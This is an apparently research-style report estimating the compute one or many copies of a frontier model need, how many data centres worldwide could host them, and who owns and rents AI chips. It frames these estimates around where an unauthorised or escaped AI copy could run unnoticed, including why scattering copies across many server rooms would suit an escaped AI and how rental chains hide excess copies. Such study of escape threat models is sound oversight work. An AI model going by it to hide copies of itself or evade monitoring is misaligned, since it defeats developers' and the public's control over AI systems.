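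DeepSeek's account is more than a year and a half old. The company's current V4-Pro model has over twice as many parameters as R1, and newer racks do far more work per chip. No AI company seems to have published an equally detailed account of its fleet since then, so the size of the largest services today can only be estimated.

### Why copies need no fast links to one another

A running copy contains everything it needs to answer a request, so copies never have to communicate with each other. An operator with many copies can use a simple program to send each new request to whichever copy has room. The operator has to deliver the weights to each site once, which takes about 20 minutes for K3 over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. After that, only requests and answers pass in and out of the site.

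This traffic is tiny for text. The highest rate in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* is 12,566 tokens a second per chip, or about 100,000 for an eight-chip server. At around four bytes per token, that is roughly three megabits a second, about as much as one low-resolution video stream.

Training is different because the sites must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI calculated what this would take for a hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters, trained for 100 days with 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites form a ring 4,800 kilometres long. They process a batch of text in about five seconds and then exchange corrections, at 16 bits per parameter. To finish the exchange in under a quarter of a second, each link must carry six petabits a second. That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable and about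 two billion times the traffic of the K3 server.

Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that training across distant sites is feasible. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would delay the training by at most five days. On a smaller scale, Google divided the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power, because a scattered system is harder to build and run. Unlike inference, training across distant sites requires dedicated cables between them.

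The chips that share one copy still need to be close together if the experts are spread among them. K3 has 92 layers with experts, and the chips exchange data twice per layer, or 184 times per token. A signal takes five milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so distance alone would add almost a second per token if two groups of chips were that far apart. But an operator can instead give each site a consecutive block of layers, so that a token's data crosses to the next site only once per block. Four servers of H100s at four sites, each 1,000 kilometres from the next, would lose about 20 milliseconds per token to distance. This figure is calculated rather than measured on K3, but it suggests that a single copy doesn't have to be in one place.

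### One copy, a thousand copies and a public service

Converting these needs into H100-equivalents makes them easier to compare with the capacity of whole data centres. By Epoch AI's figures, a chip in a GB200 rack does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion, so the GB200 chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The B300 is about as fast as the GB200 chip at 8 bits, so the eight B300s that hold K3 count as 20 H100-equivalents, compared with 32 for the H100s that Hyperstack used.

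A range of 20 to 32 H100-equivalents per copy is a working assumption, because H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, while the smallest machine that can run a copy depends on memory. Moonshot AI's K3 can fit on 16 H200s, which count as only 16 H100-equivalents because an H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. Nvidia's instructions for running K3 on GB200s use 16 chips per copy, which count as 40 H100-equivalents.

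The power figures below are based on the ratio of power to computing capacity at Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. Actual H100s are less efficient and draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server, so the DeepSeek row uses that figure.

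| Scale | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Texts or agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 20 to 32 | 17 to 27 kilowatts | 60 to 100 |
| A thousand copies of Kimi K3 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 17 to 27 megawatts | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| Public service: DeepSeek at its peak, February 2025 | about 2,200 | about 3 megawatts | about 90,000 on average |
| Public service: a million coding agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 43,000 | about 37 megawatts | 1,000,000 |

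One copy is enough for a small organisation. If it writes 60 texts at 20 tokens a second each, it produces about 100 million tokens a day. A criminal group could use it to run dozens of agents day and night, each trying to break into a different network. A government laboratory could give every member of a small team several assistants. (The number of texts comes from SGLang's B300 server, so a copy on older chips might do much less.)

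A thousand copies would produce about 100 billion tokens a day at the same rate, more than half the daily output of DeepSeek's service in February 2025. A state could use them for a large programme of cyberattacks, or set tens of thousands of agents to work on its own AI research. At Hyperstack's price for 32 H100s, renting this much hardware would cost about $560 million a year, which most criminal groups could not afford. The operator could put all the copies in one data centre of 20 to 40 megawatts, or one copy in each of a thousand server rooms. An escaped AI would have a reason to prefer the server rooms, since losing one would reduce its capacity by only a thousandth.

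The thousand copies need about ten times as many H100-equivalents as DeepSeek's service did, although they handle a similar number of texts. K3 does nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as R1, and each of the thousand servers has to hold a complete set of weights, which leaves room for few texts. Linking the same chips into larger groups would let them serve many more people, but the operator couldn't scatter them as freely.

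A public service has to make that trade, because it competes with other services on speed and price. Vaughan reports that in the Artificial Analysis test, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro served 57.5 agents per chip. At that rate, a million agents would need about 17,400 chips in some 240 racks, which would hold a few thousand sets of weights at most. An H200 served only 1.4 agents, so a million would need more than 700,000 H200s.

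The power needed for a given amount of work is also falling. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference*, tested early samples of Nvidia's next rack and found that they did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 rack when running DeepSeek R1. If other models gain as much, a service that fills a 40-megawatt site today might fit in one of under 10 megawatts.

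If each copy of K3 needs 20 to 32 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could run roughly 46,000 to 74,000 copies. This assumes that every chip at the site runs K3, with none in reserve or under repair, and that the chips have about the same ratio of memory to speed as the machines used to calculate that range. If the chips were all GB200s, with 16 used for each copy, the site could run about 37,000. A hypothetical model five times the size of K3 would need four B300 servers, or 80 H100-equivalents, per copy, so the site could run about 18,000 copies of it.

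One unauthorised copy of K3 at Colossus 2 would take up about 0.002% of the site, and a thousand copies about 2%. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because some chips are always idle or under maintenance. A thousand copies would fit easily into the unused 20 to 40%.

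## How many sites could host them

A thousand copies of Kimi K3 would take up about 2% of Colossus 2, so they would also fit at much smaller sites. Several thousand sites probably have a server that could run one copy, and perhaps two hundred could run a thousand copies. Only two sites have as much computing capacity as OpenAI was using to serve its customers in late 2025.

| What one site has to run | H100-equivalents needed | Sites on Epoch AI's map | Sites in the whole world |
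|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 20 to 32 | 99 (counted) | Unknown; perhaps 1,000 to 20,000 (rough estimate) |
| A thousand copies of Kimi K3 | 20,000 to 32,000 | 84 or 85 out of 86 (counted) | 140 to 260 (estimated) |
| A public service | 43,000 for a million coding agents, or 870,000 for OpenAI's service | 83 out of 86, or 2 out of 99 (counted) | Slightly fewer than for a thousand copies, or about 2 (estimated) |

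"Counted" means Epoch AI has identified the sites one by one, though it had to estimate their sizes. The counts include sites still under construction, at their planned size, except for the two that could hold OpenAI's service, which are already big enough. The worldwide figures are much less certain because they include sites that nobody has publicly listed.

All these figures treat accelerators as interchangeable. But Google and Amazon fill many of their sites with chips of their own design, and someone who wanted to run K3 there might have to adapt its software first.

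### The mapped sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's map covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning power for the computers. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. A site's buildings are usually within about 10 kilometres of each other. The five largest sites have 28% of the mapped IT power.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
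|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 megawatts |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 megawatts |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 megawatts |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 megawatts |

These numbers change quickly. A few days earlier, Epoch AI listed 96 sites totalling 15.1 gigawatts and put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts, which made New Carlisle the largest site by power.

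In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the world total (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, leaving more than half unmapped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an early December estimate of 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, so the unmapped share could be as low as 21% or as high as 70%.

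Some of the growth since 2025 came from construction, and some from finding sites that were already running. Globaia (2026), a group that makes data visualisations, has turned Epoch AI's data into a monthly series that helps to separate the two. The 86 sites had 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. The same sites already had about 5.8 million in November 2025, when Epoch AI knew of 2.5 million. More than half of the capacity now on the map for that month was therefore missing from it at the time. (The monthly values are approximate, because Globaia draws a straight line between the dates on which somebody observed a site.)

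Globaia's *The Build-out* arranges the sites by the size they will have when finished. Only two of the 86 will have fewer than 32,000 H100-equivalents: a site that xAI uses in Atlanta, with 11,470, and Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, with 31,885. The third smallest will have 32,239, and the other 83 will each have at least 45,174, which is enough for a public service with a million coding agents. Once all 86 are complete, they should have about 64 million H100-equivalents in total, more than four times as many as in September 2026.

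Few single sites could host a service as large as OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had split its capacity that year roughly equally between research and serving about a billion users. Serving them would therefore take about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and only Colossus 2 and Abilene have more than that. The estimate for OpenAI is uncertain enough that the number of sites that are large enough could be one or half a dozen. There are probably few unmapped sites of this size, since Epoch AI believes its data include most sites that have held or will hold the record for largest between 2024 and 2028 (*Largest AI Data Center*). OpenAI doesn't need such a site, because it can spread its users over many smaller ones.

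### From a satellite picture to a number of chips

Research on a new site usually begins with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. These sources sometimes give only a vague location. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there as Amazon's because the site resembled one the company had built in Indiana.

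A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look around it for cooling units with fans on top, a row of diesel generators for power cuts, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers 10 metres, show when builders cleared the land and put up the walls. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

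Sometimes these images also show whether the equipment is running. According to Globaia's copy of the data, snow lay in the fan openings of some cooling units at Zhangbei in December 2025. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off.

Permits add details that pictures don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and power. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, so the researchers compare the permit with other evidence.

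The next step is to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat. Epoch AI worked out how the capacity of a cooling unit depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of several hundred products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

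The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at a Google site in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts for these towers, and a calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

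If an owner has not disclosed which chips it uses, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones it was buying about three months before the building opened. The third smallest site on the map, in Dalton, Georgia, belongs to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The data list 28 megawatts of IT power and 12,750 Nvidia B300s there, or about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of a B300 relative to an H100 gives 32,239 H100-equivalents. If CoreWeave had installed older chips or left some racks empty, the satellite images would look the same but the true figure would be lower.

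Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so its errors may be larger at new sites. The researchers expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI therefore combines several kinds of evidence where it can. For Abilene, it has six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

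Estimates from satellite images are accurate enough to test a company's claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 megawatts in satellite images, according to the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). That was too little to run the site's planned 550,000 Nvidia chips at full power, even in winter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also uses satellite images to examine the Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

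### Sites missing from the map

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may never hear of some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together have a significant share of the world's computing capacity. With the same ratio of power to computing capacity as Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3,700 to 5,900 copies of K3.

The map also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, to focus on buildings designed for AI. But an owner can put a few new accelerators into an old building.

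Some large groups of accelerators are in ordinary-looking buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a single server with eight accelerators will still fit in almost any data centre.

xAI shares a data centre in Atlanta with other companies, so nobody can tell from the cooling equipment how much of the power xAI uses. Epoch AI knows about xAI's 11,000 H100s and roughly 1,450 older chips there because Business Insider reported on documents submitted to the county's development authority. At 32 H100s per copy, the H100s could run about 340 copies of K3. A tenant that had not sought the authority's approval might have left no such documents.

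China is the largest gap in the data. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the difficulty of verifying sites there from open sources. Epoch AI has published estimates for Chinese sites including Zhangbei, with about 32,000 H100-equivalents (*Alibaba Zhangbei*, 2026), a campus in the city of Ulanqab, with 123,000, and Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may own and use the chips at Ulanqab. Together, the three sites have about a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

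There are certainly more sites to find. Companies plan to build almost 90 data centres in Ulanqab alone, according to a CNN report cited in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. One campus there, Galaxy, went from nothing to 120 megawatts in less than a year. It should reach 800 megawatts, about the size of Abilene today, by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

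H100-equivalents can also understate how many copies a Chinese site could run. By that measure, Zhangbei has room for about 1,000 to 1,600 copies of K3. But Epoch AI's estimate is based on 213,211 H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The standard H20 has 96 GB of memory, so three servers with eight H20s each have 2,304 GB, as much as the eight B300s that can run K3. The site could therefore hold nearly 8,900 copies, though each would have much less computing power.

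### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) sets out, building by building, the evidence for what is inside Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the project, so Epoch AI already knew the site existed and had to work out what it contained.

Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Two later had enough cooling equipment for AI chips. The third, the North Zone, did not, so the researchers left it out of their estimate.

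They used the fans to judge when each building had started running. A moving fan leaves coloured smears in a satellite image, and these showed that Building 1 was running in June 2025. In March 2026, there was water vapour above Building 1's cooling towers but none above those of Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front of it. Building 5 started running in August, which brought the total to an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power.

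*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of the study on the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which are already operating. Epoch AI allows for unused racks by applying a reported figure for the surrounding district, where about 76% of racks are in use. This would reduce 286 megawatts to 217, which is about the IT power Epoch AI expects the four buildings to have after the last one opens in December.

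The images don't show which chips Huawei installed, so the researchers inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C is about 76% as fast as an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Both figures support the estimate of the site's power but provide no evidence about the type of chip or the share of racks in use. If every rack were full, the site would have about a third more capacity than Epoch AI estimates.

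Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 when the study came out, or about 5.5% using the higher figure for Colossus 2 that Epoch AI published later that month. Its Huawei chips are also less efficient, so the site draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. It could still run 2,500 to 4,000 copies of K3 if the model worked as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's.

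The study shows that outsiders can make a reasonable estimate of a big Chinese site once they know where it is. It is weaker evidence that they could find a small group of accelerators, because a server running one copy of K3 would use less than 0.01% of the site's IT power.

### How many sites could run a thousand copies

The map included 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, an estimated 44% of the world total. The total was therefore about 32 million, with about 18 million at unmapped sites. If every unmapped site had exactly 32,000 H100-equivalents, about 550 more sites could each run a thousand copies of K3. If 20,000 were enough for a thousand copies, there could be almost 900 more sites. Both figures are maximums, because some of the unmapped chips are at much larger sites and others are at sites too small to run a thousand copies.

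A more realistic estimate requires a guess about how the chips are spread. Suppose half of the unmapped capacity is at sites that are big enough, and these sites average 50,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. The higher number is the average for the mapped sites, and the lower one allows for the likelihood that Epoch AI found the biggest sites first. There would then be about 55 to 180 such sites, or 140 to 260 including the mapped ones. No direct evidence supports the assumption that half the unmapped capacity is at big sites. If the share were anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, the total would be between about 110 and 350.

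Most of these sites are probably in the United States, which had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity in 2025. The European Union had less than 5%. These figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. According to the paper, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together seem to have less capacity than New Carlisle.

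Lists of this kind soon go out of date. The paper, published in June, lists Australia as having no major AI site known to be operating. By September, the map included a site in Melbourne with 18,400 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that the site had started operating in August.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

The world's stock of accelerators limits how many copies can run, wherever the chips are. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 20 to 32 H100-equivalents per copy, those chips could run at most about 0.6 to 1 million copies of K3.

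Some of the chips that companies had bought were not yet in use. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install its hardware. If that delay was typical, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. With a six-month delay, the figure would have been about 12 million. This range lowers the limit to between 375,000 and 800,000 copies. If Epoch AI's estimate of the map's share is right, the stock had grown to about 32 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, which raises the limit to between 1 million and 1.6 million copies.

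Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the sales figures from reported revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and news reports, because chip makers rarely publish exact numbers. Most of the figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. The figures cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make the large majority of AI chips, and don't subtract retired chips.

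The world's data centres hold about 20 million physical AI chips, according to a July New York Times article that cites Epoch AI and is quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). If a copy of K3 takes 16 chips on average, these chips could run 1.25 million copies, which is within the range of 1 to 1.6 million. The agreement is only rough, since many older chips have too little memory for 16 of them to hold the model.

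These limits assume that every AI chip in the world stops its current work and runs K3, and they don't show how many sites would host the copies.

### How many sites have one suitable server

Hiding a single copy requires a site with eight to 32 recent accelerators. Universities, hospitals, banks, government laboratories and small cloud companies may all have that many. Epoch AI's databases concentrate on large facilities, so they don't include a worldwide count of these sites. Counts may exist for individual countries or industries, but no one could add them up unless they used the same definition of a suitable server.

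Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters and supercomputers is the closest thing to a count. It has more than 500 entries, drawn mainly from public disclosures and news reports. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI says the list covers about 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance. If the missing clusters were about as large as the listed ones, there would be 2,500 to 5,000 in all. But people write less about small clusters, so the missing ones are probably smaller and more numerous than this estimate assumes. Some listed clusters may also be too old to run K3, and several may be at the same site.

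Another estimate starts from the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of AI computing capacity to owners other than the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. If 5 to 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are in small installations of 100 to 1,000 each, there would be between 1,000 such installations (1 million H100-equivalents in groups of 1,000) and 20,000 (2 million in groups of 100). Both the share and the sizes are assumptions.

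China's data centres give some idea of how many buildings could house a suitable server. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian defence institute, reports that China had 633 large data centres in 2023, along with 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 centres for "intelligent computing". Most of the 633 may have no AI chips. But if one in five has since acquired a single server that can run K3, China has more than 120 such sites, compared with the three on Epoch AI's map in September.

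A reasonable range is therefore 1,000 to 20,000 sites, with a few thousand the most likely. The number could be higher if many companies keep one server of their own instead of renting from a cloud company. It could be as low as 100 only if almost every suitable server outside the mapped sites were in a handful of buildings, which is hard to believe when even the incomplete list has 500 clusters.

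## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they rent many of them out, and some tenants rent them out again. The owners therefore don't know what every chip is doing, which makes it harder to search the thousands of possible sites for an unauthorised copy.

People who call AI computing "concentrated" may mean that it has few owners, few users, few sites or few chip makers. The share held by the five largest differs greatly among these four groups.

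| Concentration by | The five largest | Their share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| User | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | about 38% at the end of 2025 |
| Place | Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus, Fairwater Atlanta | about 15% in late 2026 |
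| Maker | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | the large majority |

(The share for places compares the sites' capacity in November 2026 with a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents in September, so it is slightly too high.)

AI computing capacity is concentrated in the United States, which received about 72% of what chip makers supplied from 2022 to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays research by Epoch AI. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the capacity, because many of its chips are slower. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, which draws on a report from Oxford University, counts 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones. Chinese companies therefore run about 30% of these hubs, though they own only a small part of the world's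 capacity.

### How researchers estimate who owns the chips

Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

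There is no public register of chip owners, so Epoch AI infers each company's share. It assigns Google all TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 and Amazon all Trainium chips, because neither company was known to have delivered any to outside buyers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it sells to many companies and rarely names them. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that half using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia.

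Bloomberg attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres bring in about 88% of that total, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft buys none of Nvidia's other products, such as gaming chips. On that assumption, Microsoft accounts for a little over 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue (19% divided by 0.88).

Epoch AI checks these shares against each company's reported investment. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than the year before, even though AI was driving that investment up. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

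The last step converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5 to 10% less than other customers, so they get more chips for the same money:

correction = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. If h is 50%, the hyperscalers own 3 to 6% more chips than one would estimate from their share of revenue.

The 71% figure is approximate. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers, so Nvidia also has to estimate where the chips end up. The figure for Oracle's purchases before 2025 relies largely on one firm's estimate, and the estimate for Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the five companies' share of the world total at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In both versions, the five companies hold a large majority that has grown since 2024.

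The hyperscalers' share may not keep growing. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50%.

### The owners outside the five

If the hyperscalers had 71% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and Chinese companies had 5%, about 4.8 million were left. CoreWeave had about 850,000 of these and SpaceXAI about 550,000, so everyone else had roughly 3.4 million. That is enough to run 100,000 to 170,000 copies of Kimi K3.

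CoreWeave's chips are unusually well documented because the company reports its power capacity to investors. Epoch AI used those figures to calculate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 chips running at the end of 2025. If customers used them 80% of the time at typical rental prices, CoreWeave would have earned about $4.9 billion from them that year, close to the $5.1 billion it reported.

Nobody seems to have a full breakdown of the 3.4 million. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners are probably neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are at least dozens of them, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Other owners are research institutions, such as the American national laboratories, and businesses that want their own hardware for control or privacy. Tesla, for instance, has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training its AI. Some of the chips belong to projects supported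 by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but most of them are owned by companies rather than governments.

CoreWeave cites an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If this refers to computing capacity, those 15 have less than 850,000 H100-equivalents in total. At least 2.5 million would then belong to smaller neoclouds, cloud companies on other continents and organisations that aren't cloud companies. The rough count of 1,000 to 20,000 small sites was based on the assumption that small installations hold 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, which would be 30 to 60% of this group's total.

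### Who uses the capacity

The latest estimates of who uses AI chips, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, are for the end of 2025. They cover research, training and inference at the five developers believed to have the most capacity.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
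| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The five total about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the higher estimate of the world's running capacity at the time (16 million) and about half of the lower one (12 million). Epoch AI had concluded in May that their share was probably less than half.

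The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales of each type. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity its rival had.

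The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because outsiders can't see how their parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and its other services.

Smaller AI developers probably use much of the remaining capacity, along with companies that run freely available models or use AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic may gradually displace them. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

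A developer uses only some of its chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but less than a third of that went on running Claude for customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. An internal copy would run alongside that work, where no customer would encounter it.

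### Renting and subletting

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These figures come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which reports on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

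A data centre, its chips and the models run on them can all belong to different companies, as at Stargate Abilene, the second-largest known site. The data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, which is why lists of sites often name it as the owner. OpenAI rents the chips from Oracle and may use them to answer people who use its models, but as far as Epoch AI knows, it has no stake in the site.

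An AI developer can also rent chips from a competitor. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also rents part of Colossus 2, and pays up to $15 billion a year for the two. To run Claude there, Anthropic has to load the model's weights onto a rival developer's machines.

Some chains include a smaller cloud company or a reseller. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Nvidia sells chips to Oracle and various neoclouds, and reportedly rents capacity back from them to run its own cloud service. In an arrangement like Microsoft's, the neocloud that owns the chips has a contract with Microsoft and may never learn the name of Microsoft's customer.

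Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also licensed to host Claude, which their customers can use through an existing cloud account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over the chips that run its models in this way. That makes excess copies harder for the developer to notice.

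Anthropic is also starting to acquire chips of its own. Google used to keep all its TPUs and rent them out, but now also sells them for use in customers' own data centres and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. The article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. If the forecast is right, Google will directly control a smaller share of its chips than it did in 2025.

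### The few makers

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, or about two-thirds. Its lead looks larger when researchers measure how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, which depends on memory and links between chips as well as calculating speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit calculating speed grew 2.6-fold.

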